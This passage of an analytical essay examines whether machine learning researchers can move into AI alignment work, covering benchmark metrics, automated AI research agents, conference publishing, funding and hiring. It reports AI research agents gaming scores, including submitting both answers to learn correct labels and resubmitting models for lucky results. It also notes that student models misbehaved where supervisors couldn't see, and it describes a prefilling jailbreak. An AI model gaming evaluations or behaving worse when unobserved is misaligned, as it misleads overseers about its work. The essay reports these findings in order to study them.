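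Most seriously, the PGR doesn't show where the student goes wrong. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) gave strong students conflicting objectives. The students behaved well in areas the weak teacher knew about but tended to misbehave in areas it didn't, and the problem grew with the gap between the models. An average score can therefore rise while the remaining failures are concentrated where a supervisor can't see them.

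Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the analogy. GPT-4's training text was written by people, so it included human-level answers to these tasks. A superhuman system's training text will not include superhuman answers in the same way, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out. Such a system may also be very good at imitating people, whereas large models are rather bad at imitating small ones. Calculating the ceiling also requires the correct answers, which will be missing in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

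So the PGR measures progress on a stand-in for the original problem. Still, it gave outsiders something they could start on, which the earlier lists had mostly failed to do for alignment. The papers that criticise and refine it show that many did start.

### When AI agents take the well-defined problems

Problems that a newcomer can start on without much background are also good problems to give to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and reading one another's results. They reached 0.97, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

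That result was much better than anyone had expected, but it didn't carry over to a real product. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found ways to cheat that nobody on the team had predicted. For example, they found the correct label for a question by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised the score.

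*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

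Chen and colleagues made these failures gradable by defining each one as a narrow behaviour and choosing three to five benchmarks for it that a computer could score. Sycophancy, for instance, meant giving up a true answer because the user believed something else. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get 53% from an ordinary average but gets zero from a geometric mean. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

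The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The gains held on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

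For comparison, they asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the human ones after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

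The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was fair. The people never saw how their ideas had scored and could not revise them, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, which would make any researcher look better. The experiment shows that such attempts have become very cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus computing time. Eight hours from one of the human researchers, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

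In one way, this clearly makes the field easier to enter. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, most of the models they trained had two to four billion parameters, and each attempt took about half an hour on a single graphics processor. The agents mostly used standard training methods familiar to anyone who improves chatbots for a living. A capabilities researcher who wants to try a safety project can now start with agents that have read the literature, so d is smaller than it was.

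But the same agents make that researcher's most natural contribution less valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. This suggests that someone who brings one more idea for an existing benchmark adds little, though human research is still useful, since all the agents began by reading papers that people had written. Broader guidance may also still help, since Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each agent a different general direction to explore.

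The ability to turn a vague worry into something agents can work on is still scarce. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues list failures that have no benchmark because they are new or too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Someone also has to decide whether good scores mean a system is safe, which is the kind of fuzzy judgement Bowkis and colleagues least want to leave to machines.

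That is awkward for researchers who were waiting for a specific question, because agents can now do much of the work on such questions and the field most needs people who can come up with them. An experienced researcher who has designed good benchmarks elsewhere may be more valuable to safety than before, while a newcomer who wants a finished problem may be less valuable. This may not discourage people from moving, since agents that can raise a safety score can also raise a capabilities score. Automation may therefore lower c, the value of staying, at least as fast as it lowers s.

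### Do measurable problems crowd out important ones?

A researcher who wants a defined task and quick feedback now has dozens of safety problems to choose from. But researchers may pick the problems with the best scores and neglect those that matter more.

Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on two preference tests tracked general capability. A model's rank on these tests also correlated with the amount of computing used to train it, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model, and describe the result as progress on safety.

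Ren and colleagues recommend more measurement, not a return to theory. They set out plausible arguments for and against working on alignment, and show that one can't tell from the arguments alone whether a benchmark measures anything separate from capability. They found it difficult to guess in advance which benchmarks would. They therefore want anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and they count anything below 40% as low. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test of something trivial could also have one.

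Chen and colleagues' ten failures are better than the older preference tests for separating improvements in alignment from improvements in general capability. Their agents trained each model briefly, mostly on its own outputs, with no stronger model to copy, so any better behaviour is unlikely to come from greater general capability. However, the checks were meant to catch losses of capability and would not have rejected a gain.

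Benchmarks can also be valid and still leave out important dangers. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 by what each was designed to find:

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures, with triggers fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New examples of failures that people partly understand | 33 | 16% |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
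| Failures nobody had anticipated | 2 | 1% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, partly because nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. These numbers also don't show that benchmarks have displaced other work. That would require that the researchers who now build jailbreak tests would otherwise have studied something more important, and many of them might not have worked on safety at all. Neither study examined what researchers would have done instead.

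The evidence that benchmarks can give false reassurance is stronger. Of the 210, 166 mainly report how often a model passes or fails, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. A high pass rate can also mean very different things in practice. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. For an older Claude model, the refusal rates were 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content, which don't look very far apart. But requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common. On those figures the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their own formula.)

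Adding more benchmarks may not help if they share the same weakness. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the model will pass all three once in a thousand times, but if the same mistaken assumption causes all their errors, it will pass once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think that misjudging how much errors overlap could lead to a catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if every individual study is correct. They also expect AI agents trained on the same data to make the overlap worse.

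Experiments can still uncover problems that nobody had listed. Yu and colleagues point to one project that used language models to write large numbers of new tests, and another in which groups of agents interacted. These turned up surprises, including abilities that got worse as models grew and herd behavior among agents. This work suits experimental researchers well, except that no score measures how many failures remain undiscovered.

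## Can safety research be published where machine learning careers are made?

Researchers who work on one of these benchmarked problems still need to publish where it will help their careers, which mainly means NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

### Forums, preprints and workshops

Before 2022, many alignment researchers posted their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead of submitting it to conferences. On these two linked websites, readers vote on posts and argue in the comments. Paul Christiano and his co-authors presented the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in an online report. The problem lists of 2016 and 2021 came out as preprints, which authors put online without waiting for reviewers.

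This quickly reached people who already cared about alignment, but it did little for a career anywhere else. Hiring committees can't judge every subfield themselves, so they rely on venues. A main conference paper has been approved by several anonymous reviewers whom the author didn't choose, while forum votes come mostly from people who already think the subject matters. A preprint can make its author's reputation if enough researchers cite it, as they did the 2016 list, but a doctoral student can't count on that.

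Workshops were somewhere in between. They are short meetings held alongside a conference, with lighter reviewing, and most let authors submit the same work to a conference later. Committees therefore tend to treat a workshop paper as work in progress.

### What the conferences changed

ICLR's records give an official subject area for each submission only from 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counted 535 papers from 2024 in the area called "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". By 2025 the area's label on submissions began with "alignment", but ICLR's *Call for Papers* still used the older wording for both 2026 and 2027.

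According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, safety papers make up a similar share of accepted papers at each of the three main machine learning conferences. By its count, that share grew more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026.

AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, runs another large conference, which counts somewhat less in machine learning careers. It had a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and added one on alignment in 2025. Two of the alignment track's five chairs worked at Anthropic, and a third was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. AAAI repeated the track for 2026, with the stated aim of putting alignment questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research" (AAAI, 2025). The topics range from modelling human preferences to controlling systems more intelligent than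 people.

Reviewers for the track judge whether a paper tackles a central problem in making AI safe and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. Authors therefore no longer have to convince a sceptical reviewer that alignment is a proper subject. They do have to choose between this track and the main one, because AAAI won't transfer papers between them. Accepted papers count as full conference publications. AAAI gave the 2025 track its own issue of the proceedings, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists the 2026 track's papers alongside the rest in *40th AAAI 2026* (2026).

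Specialist meetings have also appeared, including the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which began in 2023, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, first held in 2025. The main conferences now hold workshops devoted to safety. In 2026 ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals, including one on the safety and security of AI agents, one on fairness in alignment, and *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, which covered interpretability, robustness and safety.

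The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for research into the computations inside neural networks, has met at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Its chairs report in *An analysis of AI generated content* that submissions more than doubled between the last two meetings, which were seven months apart. Some of the additional submissions were worthless. The chairs, who are experts in the subject, read hundreds of abstracts and often couldn't tell what a paper claimed even after three readings.

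The main conferences are still hard to get into. ICLR accepted 32.0% of 3,422 submissions in 2022, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Four years later, ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. That total includes withdrawn papers, and the rate among papers that received a decision was 39%. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Safety researchers face the same odds as everyone else, but there are far more places than there used to be. ICLR alone accepted almost five times as many papers in 2026 as in 2022.

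A safety paper can also win the highest honours. ICLR (2025) gave one of its three Outstanding Paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a chatbot's answer. If an attacker supplies the opening words of a helpful reply to a harmful request, the model may continue it. Qi and colleagues then trained models so that the protection reached further into the answer. Three reviewers gave the paper ten out of ten and the fourth gave it eight. No safety paper won in 2026, and one award proves little about ordinary papers. But this paper identified a clear failure, explained it and showed a measurable improvement, which machine learning reviewers like in any subject.

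### Do reviewers reject safety papers more often?

There seems to be no published acceptance rate for safety papers as a group. The nearest evidence comes from ICLR, which makes the reviews of rejected papers public. NeurIPS leaves that choice to authors, and few choose to do it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2024 but only 268 rejected ones, and concluded that they could not use the NeurIPS data.

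*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that human reviewers accepted 30% of ICLR 2024 papers in the area that included safety, and its figures imply a rate of 31% for the whole conference. The area had roughly 535 papers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The rate for learning theory was much higher, at 50%.

Xu and colleagues, however, list what appears to be the same area among the three with the most extreme disadvantages that year. The two descriptions seem incompatible, and Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may have affected their result. The area is a poor guide to alignment anyway, because it also includes fairness and privacy. One 2026 submission under the newer label was about federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its separate owners.

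Zhang and colleagues also had a language model compare papers in pairs and then ranked them all. This system would have accepted 51% of the safety papers but only 12% of the learning theory papers, and it favoured applied work generally. Its acceptance rate for safety is therefore probably due more to that bias than to human reviewers undervaluing the subject.

Topic makes some difference to acceptance at ICLR. Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026 by content, and acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Stronger researchers may prefer some topics, so Xu and colleagues also compared papers with the same average reviewer score, and topic still helped predict acceptance. Among 2026 papers scoring about 5 out of 10, acceptance rates in two topics typically differed by six percentage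 points. Changing topic could therefore raise or lower a researcher's chance of acceptance.

New topics tended to do better than old ones:

| Topic at ICLR | Submissions in 2026 | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fast-growing topics (average) | – | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten established topics with little or no growth (average) | – | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Reducing hallucinations | 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
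| Graph neural networks | 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Whole conference | – | 32.2% | 28.5% |

Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, is one of the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues gave to their AI agents. It is the only one of Xu and colleagues' fast-growing topics that clearly overlaps with safety, and its papers did well in 2025 and about average in 2026. Someone who had spent years on graph neural networks might well have found it easier to publish on hallucination. But the 2025 figure rests on only 39 submissions. Companies also have commercial reasons to want fewer hallucinations, so the topic's results are weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a paper on AI systems that seek power.

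All these rates also leave out papers that nobody submitted. If researchers with unusual safety ideas expect rejection and don't submit, the remaining papers will be conventional, and their acceptance rate will look healthy. The growth in accepted safety papers rules out anything like a general refusal to publish them, but not a modest penalty, since submissions could have grown enough to outweigh it.

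### Citations

Safety papers do not seem to be cited less than other AI papers, and on the best-known figures they are cited more. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles in a very large collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for all AI articles. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reports averages of 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022.

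A researcher considering alignment shouldn't expect 75% more citations. ETO used what it calls a very broad definition of AI safety, and its model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. The prominent clusters in the earlier edition included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. These large subjects have readers well outside the alignment community, so they could raise the citation average even if alignment papers were cited less.

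A few famous papers also account for most of the citations. ETO's later figures, for 2019 to 2024, give separate averages for the most-cited articles, roughly the top tenth. Removing those from the totals leaves much lower averages:

| Country of at least one author | All safety articles | Most-cited articles | Remaining articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 235.3 | about 18 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 188.8 | about 16 |
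| Germany | 32.3 | 187.2 | about 15 |
| China | 35.5 | 171.8 | about 14 |

In the American case, 14% of the articles received about two thirds of the citations. The average of 16 for AI as a whole is skewed too, so comparing the last column with it doesn't show that ordinary safety papers do no better than others. The higher average for safety papers doesn't show that ordinary ones do better either, because a few heavily cited papers could account for it. Over 45,000 articles, a lead of 12 citations each comes to 540,000 citations, which 54 papers with 10,000 citations each would supply.

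The comparison group is also a problem, because "all AI articles" includes a great deal of routine applied work that few people read. A capabilities researcher with papers at NeurIPS is already far above the average for that group, and needs to know how a typical safety paper at NeurIPS compares with a typical capabilities paper from the same year. ETO's averages don't show this, but they do make it unlikely that safety research, broadly defined, is generally neglected.

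### Complaints that remain

Some safety researchers say that reviewers dismiss arguments about catastrophic risk as speculation. The cautious problem lists of 2016 and 2021 show that authors behaved as though they expected this. The complaint is hard to test because authors left out the arguments before any reviewer could object to them.

AAAI now explicitly invites papers on superintelligence to its alignment track, and the track's criteria allow for new analyses as well as new methods. But AAAI also asks whether the authors have evaluated their approach well enough to prove it useful, which is hard to do for a system that doesn't exist. Reviewers who want such proof may not be prejudiced against safety research, and would probably be just as hard on an untested idea for making models faster.

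NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper in that track, Hua Shen and colleagues drew on more than 400 alignment papers to argue that people and AI systems must each adapt to the other. So the track can accept conceptual work on alignment. But a committee may give the whole track less credit if it hears how many submissions were flagged as AI-generated. A detector that NeurIPS ran on the track's 969 submissions for 2026 flagged 28.2% as AI-generated throughout. It flagged about 1% of ICLR's accepted papers that year, though submissions are bound to look worse than accepted papers.

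Slow peer review is only a limited obstacle to publishing safety research. ICLR took four months to decide on papers for 2026 and plans to take just under three for 2027, and in that time a company may well replace the model a paper tested. But ICLR lets authors post a preprint first, so other researchers needn't wait. Authors can also submit to journals with no fixed deadlines, and some journal papers are presented at conferences. NeurIPS will present 88 of them in 2026, 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Rushed work can still earn a researcher less credit. ICLR's call for 2027 asks experienced authors for their "slow science", which does not describe a quick test of a newly released chatbot.

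Confidentiality is harder to get around. A researcher at an AI company may be unable to describe an unreleased model, and a full account of how to extract weapons knowledge from a chatbot could help someone misuse it. ICLR also keeps all submissions public with their authors' names, including withdrawn and rejected ones, so an employer has to approve publication before knowing whether the paper will be accepted. The rule also lets colleagues find an academic's first safety paper if it doesn't get in.

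Many safety researchers could submit their work to conferences but don't. A forum post can draw informed comments within a day, while turning it into a conference paper may take weeks that the author would rather spend on the next experiment. Skipping the paper makes sense for someone whose employer cares about the research and not where it appears. But a doctoral student who does the same and then applies for a university job will have good work that the hiring committee doesn't know how to credit.

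## Is there funding and paid work for researchers who move?

Before 2022, very few organisations would pay for the researchers' time and computing that alignment work requires. The largest funder by far was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, repeats an estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024. That is an average of $42 million a year, and about 12% of everything it gave.

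The other funders were much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made small grants since 2017, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed since 2019. An academic whose ideas didn't appeal to Open Philanthropy had few other places to apply. A big new donor, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt that November. Some grantees never received what the fund had promised them.

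### How much more money there is

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

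Other donors have grown too, so the field depends somewhat less on Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates for the main funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with Coefficient Giving's share falling from 72% to 56%.

These totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and the 2026 figures include guesses. The bulletin's figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double the amount for the first half of the year. The bulletin also includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Only part of that money is for safety research. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a programme that covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wrote that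 the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in grants, but the bulletin counts them as already made.

Money committed in one year may also be paid out over several. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2026 appears to include a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Many of the commitments pay for things other than research jobs, so a threefold rise in money doesn't mean three times as many jobs.

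### What researchers could apply for

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, invited proposals on making machine learning systems safe. It planned to spend $20 million over two years (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). NSF ruled out projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, which excluded the easiest way to relabel existing work as safety research. It also ruled out work on defending systems against attackers, so many researchers who study jailbreaks had to seek funding elsewhere.

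NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 university projects, slightly more than it had planned to spend in one year. Many concern physical systems such as self-driving cars, robots and power grids, and only two are plainly about generative AI. The programme therefore suited engineers who already worked on reliable control systems better than researchers hoping to study deceptive chatbots. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total.

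In December 2023, OpenAI tried to attract newcomers with its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline. A graduate student could get $75,000 to live on for a year and another $75,000 for computing and research costs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner. According to a comment under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from his organisation, Schmidt Futures.

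The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The organisation that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was itself winding down.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own research, first offered small grants. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting areas such as finance and healthcare from AI failures. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new non-profit may have trouble paying its staff until it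 arrives.

The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, made larger grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. With £27 million available, the average grant was about £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the money and that the 60 projects came from eight countries.

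The grant winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. A grant like this suits an established professor who wants to add one safety project without changing jobs or giving up existing research.

But researchers can't always rely on another funding round. The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

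The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body, changed its plans more drastically. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that originally aimed to build AI systems with mathematically verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to one non-profit for the machine learning part, and paid up to five teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months. It then cancelled that part, calling the change a "strategic pivot". Its autumn 2026 funding call is for security software with machine-checked proofs, which requires skills that few machine learning researchers have.

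Several new options opened in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, offered grants through its *Science of Trustworthy AI* programme of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, according to a listing of *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The Transformative AI Fund is open to applications from anyone at any time, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for people to start new safety organisations and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

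| Programme | Sum | Who could apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | $20M planned, $10.9M in one announcement of awards | US universities and non-profits | Projects of up to $1.5M and four years |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $10M announced | Academic labs, non-profits, individuals, graduate students | Grants of $100,000 to $2M; student stipends and computing |
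| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund (2025) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Research projects, sometimes with extra computing |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project (2025) | £27M awarded | Researchers in many disciplines and countries | Grants of £50,000 to £1M, computing, expert advice |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI (2026 call) | Part of a £59M programme | Companies, universities, non-profits | Work on verified security software |
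| Schmidt Sciences, *Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) | Up to $1M, or $1M to over $5M, per project | Individuals, teams and institutions worldwide | Technical projects lasting one to three years |
| Coefficient Giving (2026) | Over $1B expected | Mostly organisations it finds itself; founders can apply | Salaries, computing, new organisations |

The larger grants can keep a small university group going. NSF's smaller awards, worth up to $800,000 over three years, would support two students and leave about $200,000 for everything else. An academic in machine learning who wants to try a safety project can now apply to several funders and doesn't need Open Philanthropy's approval, but money for a whole career is harder to find.

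### Who hires, and how newcomers get in

Researchers can find salaried safety work at AI companies, government institutes, non-profits and universities. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams that can study unreleased models. Government work can come with similar access. The UK AI Security Institute offers its technical staff priority access to leading models, and has recruited more than 100 of them, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

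Non-profits have become much bigger employers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio started another non-profit, LawZero, that year with $30 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, 2026). Redwood Research, known for work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years.

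The largest new employer of this kind is Resolution, which wants to combine alignment theory with experiments and use AI to speed up both. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks to arrange. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who had already given up a tenured academic post to do alignment research.

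Murfet's move is only one case, but it shows what universities have trouble matching. A research grant pays for students for a few years, but a department that appoints an assistant professor may be choosing a colleague for decades, so it has to want the subject after the grant runs out. Safety researchers can apply for general machine learning posts, where they compete with everyone else in the field. When someone like Murfet leaves a university, the field also loses a professor who could have supervised doctoral students.

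Newcomers often start with a short programme that pays them to work with an experienced researcher. MATS, the best-known independent one, matches fellows with mentors for a few months. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, and some of its fellows worked on Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's newer scheme and says that Google and its DeepMind unit place students on research teams for several months. Google's programmes cover AI in general, so students won't necessarily work on safety.

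Some of these programmes favour people who already have experience in AI safety. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream for people who want to give out grants. Relevant papers, earlier safety mentorship programmes and a job at a safety organisation all count in an applicant's favour. A capabilities researcher with a strong publication record might have none of these. But other streams may well be easier for outsiders to enter, because judging grants requires more knowledge of the field than assisting with an experiment does.

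Programmes usually measure their success by where their alumni go. If most fellows find safety jobs, the programme may have trained them well, or it may have picked people whom safety organisations would have hired anyway. A fair test would compare applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Alumni figures are also weak evidence about established researchers, since a professor or senior engineer is unlikely to want a student-style fellowship.

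### What would a researcher earn?

A move into safety can mean a raise or a large pay cut, depending on the job a researcher leaves. For an American doctoral student, OpenAI's $75,000 stipend was generous. An academic who joins a company's safety team will usually earn more. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above what is normal at universities and non-profits. But it has one of the largest grants in the field, and few other non-profits can pay as much. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for the best people, which suggests some had been losing candidates over pay.

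Resolution doesn't try to match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Those shares can be a large part of a researcher's income, and the salary ranges in job advertisements generally leave them out. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 in salary and another $300,000 a year in shares (both numbers are invented). If they moved to a non-profit that matched the salary, they would still give up $1.5 million over five years, though the shares could turn out to be worth much more or much less.

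In the earlier model, moving to the non-profit halves s for a researcher who cares only about pay, so the move can't be worthwhile even if it requires no retraining and doesn't hurt their reputation. To make up for the lower pay, the researcher would have to value the work itself at an extra $300,000 a year.

That calculation applies to someone who leaves a leading company for a non-profit. A capabilities researcher at a big company who joins a rival's safety team gives up one set of shares but receives another, and so can avoid most of the financial loss.

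### How secure is the work?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which later launched the Fast Grants. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Burns and colleagues' study of weak supervisors came out of the team's work.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for ten months, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike said publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

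This was discouraging for researchers thinking of changing field, because the company gave up the agenda in less than a year despite putting its chief scientist in charge and publicly promising resources. Someone who had joined the team from another subject might barely have finished retraining. The team's closure did not have to end its members' careers. Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar work, but a researcher with his reputation was always likely to find another job quickly. Less well-known people may find it harder to continue their research elsewhere, especially if it depends on access to one company's models.

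OpenAI broke up another group in October 2024, the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very advanced AI. Oxford University also closed its Future of Humanity Institute, one of the oldest centres for thinking about AI risk, in April 2024. The security of a university post therefore depends on its contract, and many university researchers rely on temporary grants.

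Since then the expansions have been much larger than these closures. Redwood Research is scaling up, Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Resolution is hiring quickly. But these organizations share a funder. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as Resolution's only funder at first, and the same grantmaker supports FAR.AI, Redwood and Epoch. If it changed its priorities, several employers could lose funding, and their staff could be looking for work at the same time.

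In the model's earlier example with ten working years ahead, a year of safety work had to be worth 1.33 times a year of present work. If a safety researcher loses six months in every five years to a closed team or an expired grant, a tenth of their working time is gone and the threshold rises to 1.48. If each gap lasts a full year, it rises to 1.67. A threshold of 1.67 would put off many people, but it assumes that finding another job takes a full year. When employers are hiring as eagerly as they were in 2026, an experienced researcher shouldn't lose that much time, even if closures are frequent.

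Capabilities work isn't perfectly secure either, since companies cancel projects and reorganise teams. Moving therefore adds little risk for an engineer who leaves one company job for another, but a lot for a tenured professor who resigns to join a non-profit.

### Are there too few places or too few people?

The funder Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and in its appeal for founders it calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". Both texts are meant to recruit people, so Coefficient Giving has a strong incentive to say this. The terms of its grant to Resolution are better evidence. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving would have had less reason to attach that condition if it thought suitable researchers were plentiful.

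Many applicants for funding are still rejected, even though the field is said to be short of people. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and its grants were much harder to win than a paper acceptance at ICLR. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets.

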